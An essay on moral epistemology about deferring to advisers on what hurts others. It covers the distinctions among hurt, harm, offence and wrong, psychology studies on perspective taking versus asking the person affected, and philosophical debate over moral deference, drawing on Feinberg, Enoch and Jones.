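# Deferring to Experts on What Is Hurtful

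## Wanting not to hurt others without knowing what hurts them

Deferring to experts on what is hurtful means taking the word of someone who ought to know whether an act will hurt another person. People do it when they ask a colleague about an unfamiliar custom or follow a guide to tactful language. This raises a problem in ethics and the theory of knowledge, because people who need such advice are often badly placed to judge it, and their adviser may be wrong or may even want someone to be hurt. Parts of this problem have been studied by philosophers who write on moral testimony (whether one may take moral judgements from other people), researchers who study how laypeople identify experts, and economists who model advice from people with aims of their own.

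Most people who say "you speak such good English" mean it kindly. President Donald Trump gave this compliment to President Joseph Boakai of Liberia at the White House on July 9, 2025, then asked where he had gone to school. English has been Liberia's official language since the 1800s. Mengonfia, Pronczuk and McMakin (2025) collected reactions in *Trump praises Liberian President Boakai's 'beautiful English'*. An opposition politician called the remark condescending and disrespectful. Abraham Julian Wennah, director of research at the African Methodist Episcopal University, acknowledged that some would find it condescending but, given Trump's usual style, took it as praise for Boakai's polish. Trump's senior adviser for Africa insisted it was a compliment, according to Newsday. Liberia's foreign minister said Boakai was not offended, but many Africans online were, according to Global Voices'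 *Trump's comment on Liberian president's English triggers Africans online* (2025).

Someone who has followed all this might be about to say the same thing to a new colleague. The speaker, who wants not to hurt anyone, is the *agent*. The colleague, whom the act might hurt or harm, is the *affected person*. An *adviser* is any person or institution whose word the agent might rely on. Wennah could be one, as could the foreign minister or the psychologist Derald Wing Sue, whom Fortune (2019) interviewed about such remarks. Sue, who was born in Portland, Oregon, allows that people who praise his English may intend a compliment, but he hears that he is "a perpetual alien or foreigner in my country".

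### Hurt, harm, offence and wrong

These advisers disagree partly because they are not all talking about the same thing. Boakai's feelings are separate from the standing of Liberians, and neither determines whether Trump did anything wrong.

*Hurt* is pain, distress or injured feeling. It does not require malice, and good intentions do much more to prevent resentment than to prevent hurt. *Hurt Feelings* (Shoemaker 2019) defines hurt feelings, in the central case, as a pained response to finding that people who matter to us think or feel worse about us than we had hoped, expected or believed. In one of its examples, Mitzy drops in on her close friend Livia and sees the birthday present she gave Livia last week in the trash. Even if Livia had every reason to think Mitzy was unsentimental about gifts, and so showed no ill will, Mitzy is still hurt because Livia disliked the present.

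*Harm* is a setback to a person's interests, whether or not the person feels it. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg took this idea from jurisprudence and worked it out in detail. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he says that a person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, so that he gains or loses depending on how it fares. To harm him is to block or thwart such an interest. Some interests are in welfare, such as health, enough money, and other things people need whatever their goals. Feinberg calls other interests ulterior, and these rest on stable long-range aims such as writing a book or raising a family. Wanting something badly is not enough to give a person a stake in it. Most football fans who have not bet on a match have no interest in their team's winning, so their disappointment at a defeat is not a harm.

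Feinberg also distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which means that the wanted thing happens, from satisfaction, the contentment that usually follows. Each can occur without the other. He therefore measures harm by whether events thwart a person's aims, not by how the person feels about the events.

A person can therefore be hurt without being harmed, or harmed without being hurt. Physiotherapy on a stiff knee hurts, but it serves the patient's interest in walking. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, makes the same point with a strenuous workout, though he calls the feeling "pain" and uses "hurt" for setbacks, some of which nobody feels. A secret affair is the obvious example of harm without hurt, but Feinberg notes that some critics reject the interest behind it because it seems to treat a spouse's affections as property. He prefers the case of a libel that spreads among hundreds of people in a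 remote part of the country and makes its victim an object of scorn there, without the victim ever learning of it. He also describes a man who spends thirty years building an institution. It collapses a month before his death, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented. His friends have spared him hurt, but his life's work is still in ruins. An adviser who says "he will never know" has therefore addressed only whether the person will be hurt, not whether he will be harmed.

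The political philosopher Emily McTernan, whom Bennett (2024) quotes at length in *Should I get angry*, holds that a person takes *offence* when she perceives an act as an affront to her social standing. She feels estranged from whoever did it, if only for a moment, and tends to withdraw. Bennett doubts that withdrawal distinguishes offence from anger, and gives the example of a man in a pub who is offended because he thinks a stranger has stared at him, and picks a fight. On either view offence need not hurt, and McTernan (2024) says it is not always even unpleasant. Her account also covers the standing of one's group, so a listener in Monrovia could take offence at a remark that did not trouble Boakai himself. Offence also does not show that anyone has been harmed. Feinberg observes in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that people take genuine offence at many useful or harmless things,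 from advertisements to inane chatter.

A *wrong*, finally, is an act that treats someone unjustly. Justified criticism can hurt someone without wronging them. Another of Shoemaker's characters, Vincent, is at a party when he overhears a friend tell someone who asked that his artwork is amateurish. If she is right and had no reason to expect him to hear, it is hard to see how she wronged him. An act can also harm someone without wronging them. Cohen repeats Feinberg's example of a person so frail that a sneeze could knock him over. The fall would set back his interests, but the sneezer would not have wronged him.

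Cohen recounts that in *Harm to Others* (1984) Feinberg narrowed the word "harm" for legal purposes, so that only setbacks that are also wrongs count when one asks what the state may forbid. That restriction suits a legislator, but someone who wants to spare other people also has reason to care about the frail man's fall, so the wider sense is more useful to them. Some philosophers distrust the concept in any sense. Cohen cites Ben Bradley, who calls the existing definitions a "mess" and would replace them, and John Horton, who thinks nobody can divide harmful from harmless actions without controversy. Cohen answers that there are clear cases on both sides, and that one can reason from these by analogy to the disputed ones. That seems right, but it leaves much to judgement in the disputed cases, which are the ones people seek advice about.

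### Asking for facts and asking for verdicts

*What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* (Matheson 2017) defines deferring as coming to believe something merely because one discovers that another person believes it. The person who defers adopts the judgement without seeing for herself why it is right. Nobody objects to this on a botanical question, such as whether a tree is an elm. Matheson contrasts that case with Melanie, a historian who meets an applied ethicist at a party. She asks for the ethicist's position on eating meat, but not the arguments for it, and comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because the ethicist does. If Melanie already has all the relevant non-moral facts, this is *pure moral deference*. Whether anything is wrong with it has long been disputed. McGrath defends the sceptical side in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*.

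Much of what the agent needs to know is factual, such as whether a remark distresses people who hear it often. Evidence can bear directly on that question, which is separate from whether it is wrong to make the remark. *Where are you really from?* (Leung and Collitt, 2026) reports a national survey in which 55% of Asian Americans said they regularly face assumptions of foreignness, meaning that people ask where they are "really from" or assume they speak no English. Among those born in the United States, 29% of those who regularly face such assumptions felt that they belonged in the country only a little or not at all, compared with 10% of those who do not. Their average scores on a standard scale of psychological distress were 7.8 and 4 respectively. These are correlations, and unhappy people may notice or remember slights more readily. The survey also asked about assumptions of foreignness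 in general, not about the compliment. But it is the right sort of evidence, and an agent could have learned from it without taking anyone's moral opinion on trust.

A survey could not settle in the same way whether it is wrong to cause some distress, because that depends on what the speaker owes the listener, what good the remark does, and perhaps what the speaker could have known. In practice, advisers tend to give facts and moral verdicts together. By calling the compliment a "microaggression", Sue at once reports that it wounds, interprets what it reveals about the speaker, and condemns it. Someone who already thinks it bad to cause needless distress can often accept only the report and draw the moral conclusion herself. That works for a compliment, since little is lost by leaving it out. It works less well if Vincent directly asks his friend what she thinks of his art, because the distress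 is then easy to predict and the only difficulty is weighing it against other considerations.

### The dilemma

Even for plain facts about distress, the agent has to choose whom to believe. The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. The agent's own judgement of what hurts others is unreliable.
2. Some advisers know more about it than the agent does.
3. Some advisers are mistaken, and some are hostile, meaning that they want the harm that the agent is trying to avoid.
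4. Telling the good advisers from the bad takes the very judgement that the agent lacks.
5. Therefore the agent can rely on no one.

The first premise is true of many sincere people some of the time, as the well-meant compliment shows. On the second, *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes McGrath's claim that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, one would expect some people to be better placed than others to discover them. The premise needs no such condition when it concerns distress, since someone who has heard a remark a hundred times knows things about its effect that a first-time speaker does not. The third premise is hard to deny. That leaves the fourth premise, which restates what philosophers call the *credentials problem*: those who need a moral expert lack the means to recognise one.

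On a strict reading of premise 4, an agent without good judgement about hurt can tell good advisers from bad no better than chance. A looser reading is that she can sort them imperfectly, and that good judgement would help a great deal. Only the strict reading supports the conclusion. Suppose that an agent judging alone is right 60% of the time. Half of the available advisers are good and are right 90% of the time. The other half, through error or malice, are right 30% of the time. If she picks an adviser at random, her chance of being right is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6, the same as if she judged alone. If she has a modest ability to tell advisers apart and picks a good one two times in three, she will still make many mistakes, but her chance of being right rises to (2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7.

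The strict reading is not quite enough to justify pessimism either. If eight in ten advisers were good, one picked at random would be right with probability 0.78, well above the agent's chance of being right alone. A pessimist must also claim that bad advisers are common, or at least that the agent cannot estimate how common they are.

The strict reading may also describe few real people. Someone who did not foresee that a remark would hurt can often see afterwards that it did, just as someone who cannot repair a car can usually tell whether it runs. If an adviser keeps clearing remarks that are met with silence at the dinner table, the agent has some reason to doubt the adviser. This check fails for harms that nobody feels, such as the distant libel, and when people hide their hurt. Boakai's government, for example, had a motive to say that it took no offence, whatever the president felt,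 because American support had made up almost 2.6% of Liberia's national income, a larger share than in any other country.

### How advisers fail

Through error or ill will, an adviser can wrongly give a *clearance*, which is advice that an act is harmless, or a *warning*, which is advice that it is hurtful. An agent who follows a false clearance hurts someone, while one who follows a false warning holds back from something innocent or kind and may think badly of people who do it.

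American universities appear to have given students a false warning about what offends people. Friedersdorf (2017), in *Who Is Competent to Decide What Offends?*, describes a training sheet that seems to have started in the University of California system and then spread to other universities and the Philadelphia courts. It listed "You speak good English" and "America is a melting pot" among racial microaggressions that send hostile or demeaning messages. Friedersdorf compared the sheet with the Cato Institute's *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey* (2017), a poll of 2,300 people that included similar sentences. In the poll, 77% of Latino respondents said that it was not offensive to tell a recent immigrant "you speak good English", and 77% of African Americans said the same of the melting pot sentence. He argues that students who trusted the sheet left college with false confidence about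 what offends others and a low opinion of people who had meant to be friendly.

His case is good but incomplete. The question was about a recent immigrant, who may have worked hard at the language and be glad that someone noticed, whereas Sue, who complains of the remark, was born in Oregon. Friedersdorf had found no comparable figures for Asian Americans, the group for whom Leung and Collitt later found assumptions of foreignness most common. The poll also asked about offence rather than hurt. And if 77% do not find a remark offensive, up to 23% might, which is a large share for someone who wants to hurt nobody. Most likely, the sheet's compilers took a warning that holds for some listeners and applied it to all of them.

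There is no need to suspect those compilers of malice, but a hostile adviser misleads people on purpose. Suppose a newcomer to an office asks whether a colleague minds her nickname, and the person she asks enjoys seeing that colleague humiliated. He will say that the colleague loves it. He can do as much damage with a false warning. If he wants the colleague isolated after a bereavement, he can tell everyone that she finds condolences painful. An agent who assumes caution is safe will believe both lies, and the second more readily, because acting on it only requires staying away.

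## Judging hurt by imagination and by asking the person affected

An agent who fears a lie about a bereaved colleague can, instead of consulting an adviser, imagine how she would feel in the colleague's place or ask the colleague. Psychologists have tested both methods, mostly by having one person predict what another feels or thinks and comparing the prediction with the other person's own answer. Imagination does much worse in these tests than people expect. Asking does better, but it shows whether something hurt more reliably than whether it did harm or was wrong.

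### Putting oneself in another's shoes

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, first tested whether people expect imagining another person's position to help them understand that person. They recruited 336 people online and described one of eight tests of social understanding to each. Each person then guessed whether people told to imagine themselves in the other person's position would do better or worse on the test than people given no special instructions. About 68% expected them to do better, 16% expected them to do worse, and 16% expected no difference.

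The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, most participants looked at photographs of strangers' faces, postures or eyes and said what the person was feeling. Others sorted genuine smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people on video were lying. Participants who took the stranger's perspective tried harder and generally took longer, but they were less accurate than those not asked to do so. The average loss was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. In one experiment with an effect of that size, perspective takers named the right emotion for 19.1 of 24 faces, and the others for 19.8. Few experiments showed a clear loss individually, and one of the three on fake smiles showed a gain. Perspective takers were also a little less confident in their answers.

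Because a photograph of a stranger reveals little, most participants in the next nine experiments instead predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or of a stranger they had just met. Perspective taking still did not help. It slightly reduced accuracy on one measure (by 0.16 standard deviations) and made no reliable difference on two others. It did not reliably change confidence either. With or without it, participants greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right, for both partners and strangers.

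Perspective taking did make people somewhat less self-centred. In one task, participants estimated where a girl would look for her violin, knowing that her sister had moved it while she was out. Those who took the girl's perspective were less inclined to assume that she knew what they knew. But setting aside one's own view improves a judgement only if the view that replaces it is more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that they agreed. A man who sees no harm in praising a Liberian's English, and then tries to imagine being Liberian, may only be replacing a guess based on himself with one based on his beliefs about Liberians.

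These experiments tested the effect of instructing people to imagine another person's perspective, which people may do without being told. In many of the face-reading experiments, participants who received no instruction still rated their effort to adopt the other person's perspective at around 5 on a 7-point scale. The results therefore suggest that extra effort does not help, but they do not suggest that ordinary imagination contributes nothing. None of the tasks involved judging whether a remark would hurt someone. Still, a conscientious agent who is unsure is likely to try harder, and there is little evidence that this will make her more accurate.

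Imagining another person's perspective may not make an agent more sympathetic. In *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025) ran five preregistered studies with 4,776 participants, trying to reproduce exercises that had previously made people more empathetic towards members of other groups. The exercises did not increase empathy and could reduce it. Sympathy can also grow without understanding. In the experiments in *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases*, taking the perspective of American Indians made people feel more but left their biases in place. An agent moved by what she imagines should not treat the strength of her feeling as a sign that she has imagined correctly.

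### Undergoing some of it oneself

Imagination fails partly because people who are comfortable find it hard to appreciate discomfort. Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter Morris and George Loewenstein tested this on judgements about torture, after American officials had played down the distress caused by certain interrogation techniques. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crossing the Line* describes their four studies, which dealt with solitary confinement, sleep deprivation and extreme cold. Some participants underwent a mild version of the suffering. The researchers excluded people from an online ball-tossing game to make them feel isolated, and used a three-hour night class to study tiredness. In the study of cold, some participants kept one arm in ice water while they made their judgements, and others kept one in water at room temperature.

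All the participants then rated how painful and how ethical the real technique was. In every study, those who had just undergone the mild version rated the technique as more painful and less acceptable than the others did. But ten minutes after taking their arms out of the ice water, participants judged extreme cold much as those who had not been exposed to the cold did.

These studies show that people's ratings of the same practice change with their own state. They didn't measure the pain of a real prisoner in a cold cell, so it is a further inference that the comfortable raters were the ones in error. For extreme cold the inference is easy, since a night in a cold cell is surely worse than a few minutes with one arm in a bucket. Loewenstein advises people to overcompensate by defining torture very broadly, and not to rely on empathy. This is good advice for torture, because little of value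 is lost if a government avoids a practice that turns out to be less painful than it seemed. It works less well for compliments and condolences, because withholding them can also hurt.

If mild pain helps people judge severe pain, going through the same experience might help more. *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) reports five experiments in which people estimated a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the pictures themselves. Looking at the pictures made them substantially more accurate, but they overestimated how well they had done by reading faces. They thought that faces reveal more, and that people's reactions to the same thing differ more, than they really do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others’ Minds, ‘Being’ Them Beats Reading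 Them*, the researchers had expected something like this because people tend to assume that feelings show involuntarily in behaviour.

Putting yourself in the other person's place works well for hurts that depend mainly on the present situation. A manager can find out whether a chair becomes painful by the end of a shift by sitting in it for a shift. But much of a remark's effect comes from the listener's past. A white American from Ohio who is praised for his English hears the same words that Derald Wing Sue hears, but he has not spent a lifetime being taken for a foreigner.

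In the four studies of *Different faces of empathy* (2020), 803 participants watched videos of people describing upsetting events in their own lives, such as signs that a partner was cheating, and rated what those people had felt. Participants who were more familiar with that kind of event were less accurate, although Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer had expected them to be more accurate. The result held in two preregistered studies with new videos. In the last study, participants who had been through something similar were more distressed by the video, which partly explained their errors.

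Two details of the first study weaken its result a little. Participants counted as familiar with an event if it had happened to someone they knew, and the women in the videos rated their own emotions about a year after the recording, so accuracy was measured partly against their memories. The finding is also compatible with the picture experiments, because two people looking at the same picture are reacting to the same thing, whereas a viewer who remembers her own break-up is reacting to a different one. People are most tempted to say "I know exactly how you feel" when they vividly remember a similar experience of their own, and that memory may be what misleads them.

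Watching works better when the pain is physical and happening now. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*, observers' ratings of other people's pain tracked the sufferers' own ratings fairly well (a correlation of about 0.65), whether they watched by live video or on a recording. On average, observers overestimated or underestimated the pain by about two points or less on a scale from 0 to 100, but individual ratings were often much further off. An agent can use this ability to notice that she should stop, but it is less useful beforehand, when there is no reaction to see.

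### What asking adds

In their final experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagination with conversation. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a 7-point scale, how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, some spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and some spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

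| What predictors did first | Exactly right, of 20 | Thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would have got about three right. Asking clearly helped, although even then predictors missed more than half, because they had heard opinions in words and had to turn them into numbers. In a third version of the conversation, predictors asked about only half the statements, and they improved only on that half. This is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, but hurts may often be unrelated too. For example, knowing that a colleague does not mind her nickname does not tell you whether she wants condolences.

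The gain extends beyond couples to strangers. In *Walking in or Talking with Others' Shoes*, strangers who talked on Zoom for five minutes about several topics afterwards judged each other's attitudes more accurately than people who had only watched the person they were judging speak about her experiences with those topics.

People seldom make full use of the chance to ask. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three studies of how often people ask when they can. In the first, 46 participants predicted how happy a chat partner would be with various divisions of money. Only 12 asked their partner anything relevant, even though the chat window filled half the screen. In the third study, on attitudes, 70% asked something but only 12.5% asked thoroughly. Confident people were less likely to ask, and telling participants that asking was the best strategy did not make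 them ask more.

Asking improved predictions in the second and third studies but not in the first. Most people presumably feel similarly about getting three euros when someone else gets seven, so participants could predict well from their own reactions. Asking matters most when people's reactions differ, and the agent may not know that they do.

Vanity can also keep people from asking. The same article cites research in which gift givers wrongly believed that people would value a requested present less than one the giver had thought of. Someone who prides herself on tact may similarly feel that a considerate person should not need to ask.

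### Authority over hurt, harm and wrong

Suppose the agent does ask, and her colleague says that the nickname hurts. Ordinarily that settles the matter. Philosophers call the colleague's special standing *first-person authority*, and for hurt it has two sources. First, pain and distress are experiences, so the colleague cannot be hurt without feeling it. Second, everyone else has to infer her distress from evidence such as her face, voice or behaviour, but she does not.

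Despite this authority, her report can still be wrong. People lie about what they feel, misremember it, or realise only hours later that something has been bothering them. But anyone who wants to overrule her needs a particular reason to think she is insincere or confused, and it is not enough that the remark would not have hurt him.

Eyal and colleagues note that people's reports of their conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes are the best available predictors of their behaviour, but that people are often wrong when they explain how their own minds work. So the colleague's word is good evidence that the nickname hurts, but weaker evidence of why. She might say that it sounds childish when she really minds that only one man uses it. An agent who acted on her explanation would look for a more grown-up nickname, and might hurt her again.

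The person affected also has less authority about her future feelings. If she says "I won't mind if you criticise my talk tomorrow", she is predicting a feeling rather than reporting one, and she is doing it while calm. Loewenstein holds that people in one emotional state cannot appreciate or predict another. Asking her beforehand is therefore less reliable than asking her afterwards, but afterwards it is too late for the agent to choose not to act.

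Harm, on Feinberg's account, depends on how a person's interests fare, and others may know more about that than she does. Someone who hasn't heard about a libel against her spreading in a distant region would sincerely deny that anything had happened to her. A factory worker who feels well may be breathing something that is damaging his lungs. The affected person does know a great deal about her own aims, which help determine what would count as a setback. For example, a stranger can't judge how much a hurt finger sets a woman back without knowing that she is a violinist. But whether an event has blocked her aims is a factual question, which a doctor or an accountant may answer better.

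The affected person does not have this kind of special authority on whether an act was wrong. Vincent is the authority on how much his friend's remark about his art stung, but not on whether she was free to make it. He is a party to the dispute, and people tend to judge their own cases generously. People who often suffer a kind of mistreatment may well learn to recognise it when others miss it. But they would have gained that knowledge from experience, and others could challenge it with evidence and argument in a way that nobody can quite challenge a report of pain.

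### Where asking fails

Even on hurt, asking works only if the person answers honestly, and people can have good reasons not to. If the colleague's manager asks her in front of the whole office whether she minds her nickname, she will probably say that she loves it. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* cites research in which trust and perceptions of power affected how much information negotiators sought and used. Asking can also fail even if the person isn't afraid to answer, because the asker doesn't wait for the answer. The paper cites studies in which doctors interrupted their patients after 23 seconds on average, so many patients never voiced their worries.

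Others may also judge a person more harshly for admitting to being in pain. Harvard Magazine's *Torturers think victims expressing pain are guilty* describes an experiment by the psychologists Gray and Wegner in which participants listened to a woman enduring cold water. She stayed stoic in one version and complained more and more in another. She confessed in neither, but participants who heard her complain thought she was more likely to be guilty. Gray and Wegner attribute this to the listeners feeling complicit in her suffering and needing to believe she deserved it. The stakes are lower in an office, but someone who has used a cruel nickname for years has a similar motive to conclude that its target is difficult, and the target may sense this and keep quiet.

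An agent can make it easier for the person to answer honestly by asking in private, and by asking about a preference ("would you rather I used your full name?") instead of asking for what amounts to an accusation.

Adaptation is harder to deal with because the person may be sincere. People who have lived with bad treatment for a long time often come to expect it, and philosophers call the reduced wishes that result *adaptive preferences*. A wife whose husband has always controlled the money may say that it does not upset her. She may be hiding her distress, she may have stopped noticing it, or she may no longer feel any. In the last case her report about hurt is correct, but she is still harmed because she cannot leave, save or plan, whether or not she minds. Adaptation therefore does the most damage when an agent concludes from a report like hers that the person is not harmed.

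This reasoning can be abused. An agent who discounts every "I don't mind" as adaptation is relying on her own imagination again. To discount the answer, she needs independent evidence of adaptation, such as that the person has never had an alternative, or that others who escaped the same treatment came to see it differently.

Some people cannot answer, such as infants, people with advanced dementia and anyone who is unconscious. An agent can watch those who are awake for signs of distress, but she cannot check her judgment against the person's own rating if they will never be able to give one. In the pain study, the observers' accuracy could be checked because the people they judged could also rate their own pain.

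Asking is also harder when a remark has a large audience. Asking one colleague is enough if the remark is meant only for her, but a lecturer speaks to a whole room, and the people in it may disagree. Suppose that 23% of them would mind a certain phrase. If the lecturer asks three of them at random, the chance that none objects is 0.77³, or about 46%. With ten people it falls to about 7%. So a lecturer who consults a few friends will often hear no objection to a phrase that others in the room would mind, even if all the friends are honest. Friends are also not a random sample, and relying on a group's spokesperson raises further difficulties. Even a perfect survey would not tell the lecturer what to do about a phrase that hurts a quarter of the room and pleases the rest.

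Finally, being asked can be a burden. If an Asian American employee's colleagues all ask her what is offensive, she has extra work to do, and each question reminds her that they see her as different. A widow may not want to explain again how she would like people to treat her. Sometimes asking also causes the hurt it was meant to prevent. If Vincent's friend asks whether it would hurt him to learn that she thinks his art is amateurish, she reveals that she thinks so.

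### Denials, counter-accusations and false claims

An honest agent who asks two people may hear two claims of hurt that seem to cancel out. Suppose the colleague says a man in the office has been humiliating her with the nickname. When the agent asks him about it, he says he has hardly ever used it, calls her unstable, and complains that she is persecuting him. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd named this pattern DARVO, for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender".

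The reversal can confuse a listener who takes claims of hurt seriously, because the accused man may really be hurt. Being accused is painful whether or not one is guilty. First-person authority therefore does not help the agent choose between him and his colleague, but she can accept that both are distressed and then ask who did what. Neither has special authority on that question, and other people in the office may have evidence. The counter-accusation succeeds only if she treats his distress as evidence that he did nothing or that the colleague is at fault. The pattern does not prove his guilt either, because an innocent man would also deny the charge, might well attack the person who made it, and would be right to call himself the victim.

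Some claims of hurt are false. A person may claim distress to win an argument, to get a rival into trouble, or to stop someone saying something true. It is difficult to say how common this is, partly because of first-person authority. To count false claims, a researcher would have to know what people felt without relying on what they say. Claims about events, such as "he hit me", are easier to check, but many remain unresolved, and the estimated rate of false claims depends heavily on how researchers count those. If investigators examine 100 accusations, confirm 35, refute 5 and cannot settle the other 60, the share that is false could be anywhere from 5% to 65%. Even an exact rate for formal accusations would be a poor guide to what people tell their colleagues over lunch, where the rewards and risks of lying are different.

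A person can often act sensibly without knowing how often such claims are false, because the consequences of believing a false one vary so much. She loses almost nothing by dropping a nickname that nobody really minded. But if she helps drive a man out of his job over an invented injury, she contributes to the kind of harm she wanted to avoid. A request to help remove someone from his job therefore calls for evidence about what happened, however sincere the person making it appears.

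### What is left for an adviser

People are better at reporting distress than at explaining it, so an adviser can help identify the causes. When someone is hurt by a nickname, for example, a psychologist who has compared many cases may know whether the hurt comes from the name itself, from the presence of an audience, or from constant repetition. The person affected may find this hard to tell from her own case alone, where all three occur together.

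Imagining how someone feels and asking them can also both miss delayed effects. A child who laughs along with teasing, and honestly says at the time that it doesn't hurt, may be avoiding school months later. Only someone who has followed many children over time, such as a teacher or researcher, can say how often that happens.

An adviser can also know about patterns across many people, such as those in Leung and Collitt's survey of Asian Americans. No single respondent could have told the agent about these patterns, however well the respondent knew her own mind. The agent still has to ask the person affected to decide whether that person is typical.

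Some people cannot answer when asked what hurts them. A nurse who has spent years with dementia patients may recognise that a certain restlessness means pain, because she has seen it stop when the pain was treated. An adviser's knowledge is most valuable in such cases, but it is also hardest to check, because the one person who could contradict the nurse cannot speak.

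## Arguments for and against taking moral judgements on trust

Suppose a nurse tells a woman that her father, who has dementia, finds his daily bath painful. The daughter already thinks it wrong to hurt him just to keep him tidy, so she concludes that the daily baths are wrong. She has taken a fact from the nurse and drawn the moral conclusion herself, which philosophers call *impure moral deference*. Suppose instead that the daughter already knows how much the baths hurt, how far they reduce the risk of infection, and how much her father used to care about being clean, but still can't tell whether it would be wrong to continue. The nurse says it would, and the daughter believes it because the nurse does. This is *pure moral deference*, like Melanie's when she took the ethicist's word about eating meat.

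Relying on the nurse for the moral verdict bothers many philosophers, though hardly anyone objects to relying on her for facts. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, says that it seems important to make up your own mind on a moral question. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there would be something wrong with people who simply believed its answers, even if they knew it was reliable. Philosophers who share this reaction are called *pessimists* about moral deference, and their opponents are called *optimists*.

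Howell also thinks some pure deference is worse than the rest. A person torn between honesty and respect for her parents may ask a priest to weigh the two using values she already holds. Howell calls this *derivative* deference and finds it only somewhat troubling. He is more troubled by *foundational* deference, in which she takes the value itself from the priest. The daughter's deference is derivative if the nurse weighs pain against cleanliness by the daughter's own standards, but foundational if the nurse's answer rests on a principle new to the daughter, such as that carers must never override a patient's resistance.

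### Enoch's argument from the risk of doing wrong

The philosopher David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference*. His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Other things equal, a person ought to minimise the risk that she will do wrong.
2. If an adviser is more reliable than she is on a moral question, following the adviser lowers that risk.
3. Therefore, other things equal, she ought to follow the adviser.

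Suppose the daughter faces 100 yes-or-no moral questions about her father's care. She would answer 70 correctly and the nurse 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the nurse will be right on 27 of those. The daughter would do wrong 30 times if she always acted on her own view and 10 times if she always deferred to the nurse, and her father would suffer most of the harm.

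*Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* (Dowding 2023) quotes Enoch's main example at length. Whenever fighting breaks out in the Middle East, the narrator, an Israeli, tends at first to think his country's part in it is justified. Within a few weeks he is often ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon makes from the first day the criticisms that the narrator accepts only later. When a new conflict begins, the narrator has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. He knows every relevant fact that Alon knows, and he thinks the war is justified, but Alon does not. Enoch holds that the narrator should believe Alon and vote against funding the war.

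*Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden, 2015) illustrates the risk of refusing to defer. Gillian is stranded on an island whose inhabitants are at war, and she must decide at once whether she may shoot a man who might mean her no harm. She can carry a device that shows her a moral expert's beliefs, or take a pill that brings her instantly to the conclusion she would reach herself with plenty of time. The expert is more likely to be right than Gillian would be, even with that time. A strict pessimist about moral deference would tell her to take the pill, despite the higher chance of shooting someone wrongly. Milder pessimists, who say only that there is always some reason not to defer, can let her take the device.

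Harman (2015) challenges Enoch's starting point. On Harman's view, a person should do what morality actually requires, however uncertain she is. Otherwise, people who do wrong because they hold a false moral view would be blameless, and they are not. But even if Harman is right, the daughter still has to find out what morality requires, and the nurse's opinion may be the best evidence she has.

A more serious limitation is that the argument depends on knowing how reliable the adviser is. Enoch's narrator knows Alon's record, or at least wholeheartedly believes in it, and the nurse's 90% reliability was an assumption. If the nurse might be right only 30% of the time, the daughter gains by deferring only if she is more than two-thirds confident that the 90% figure is correct.

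Howell calls the risk of manipulation "a bit of a red herring", because adopting someone's moral belief would still seem odd even if a brain scan showed that the person sincerely held it. This is a good reason to think that the risk of manipulation does not explain the oddness. But manipulation is still a practical danger for an agent who suspects that her adviser enjoys seeing people hurt, because she cannot check the adviser's sincerity with a brain scan.

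Dowding objects that the narrator's evidence for Alon's judgement is his own later agreement with it. The narrator is therefore betting that Alon, who keeps a cool head, can predict what the narrator will think once the patriotic emotion fades. In Dowding's view, this doesn't give Alon any authority on moral questions. This seems a fair description of the example, but it doesn't change the practical advice, and Dowding agrees that the narrator should vote with Alon. The narrator can check Alon's record only because his own judgement recovers after a few weeks, so the example is less helpful to someone whose judgement seldom recovers.

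### The man who could not see sexism

Peter, in an example from Jones (1999), is closer to that position. He had lived for two years in a cooperative house that admitted new members only by unanimous vote. He opposed sexism but was bad at recognising it unless it was blatant. Women in the house rejected several men as sexist, and Peter often could not see why, even when they gave their reasons. He thought it irresponsible simply to trust them, so he moved out. Jones thinks he should have taken their word. He had some evidence that they noticed things he missed, because in other cases he had seen the sexism once someone explained it.

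Reviewing Jones's article, Wiland (1999) doubted that Peter needed any moral testimony. If Peter already believes that treating people differently by sex is generally wrong, the women need only tell him that a candidate did so, so his deference is impure. Jones replied that the principle won't work in a society where almost every norm of social interaction depends on gender. A man who holds doors only for women and a man who interrupts only women both treat the sexes differently, so Peter would still have to know which to object to.

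Jones is probably right about what Peter needed to call someone sexist. But if he had only wanted to spare his housemates distress, something like Wiland's suggestion would have worked well. He could have asked which candidates' behaviour had upset them and voted accordingly, without deciding whether the behaviour was sexist.

Wiland also thinks it is more natural to speak of trusting advice about what to do than of trusting testimony about what to believe. Jones answers that advice usually demands more of the adviser. A housemate must know a good deal about Peter's other values to tell him "vote against him", but not to tell him "that remark was sexist". This matters to someone who consults strangers, because they may be able to judge a remark without knowing enough about her to advise her on what to do.

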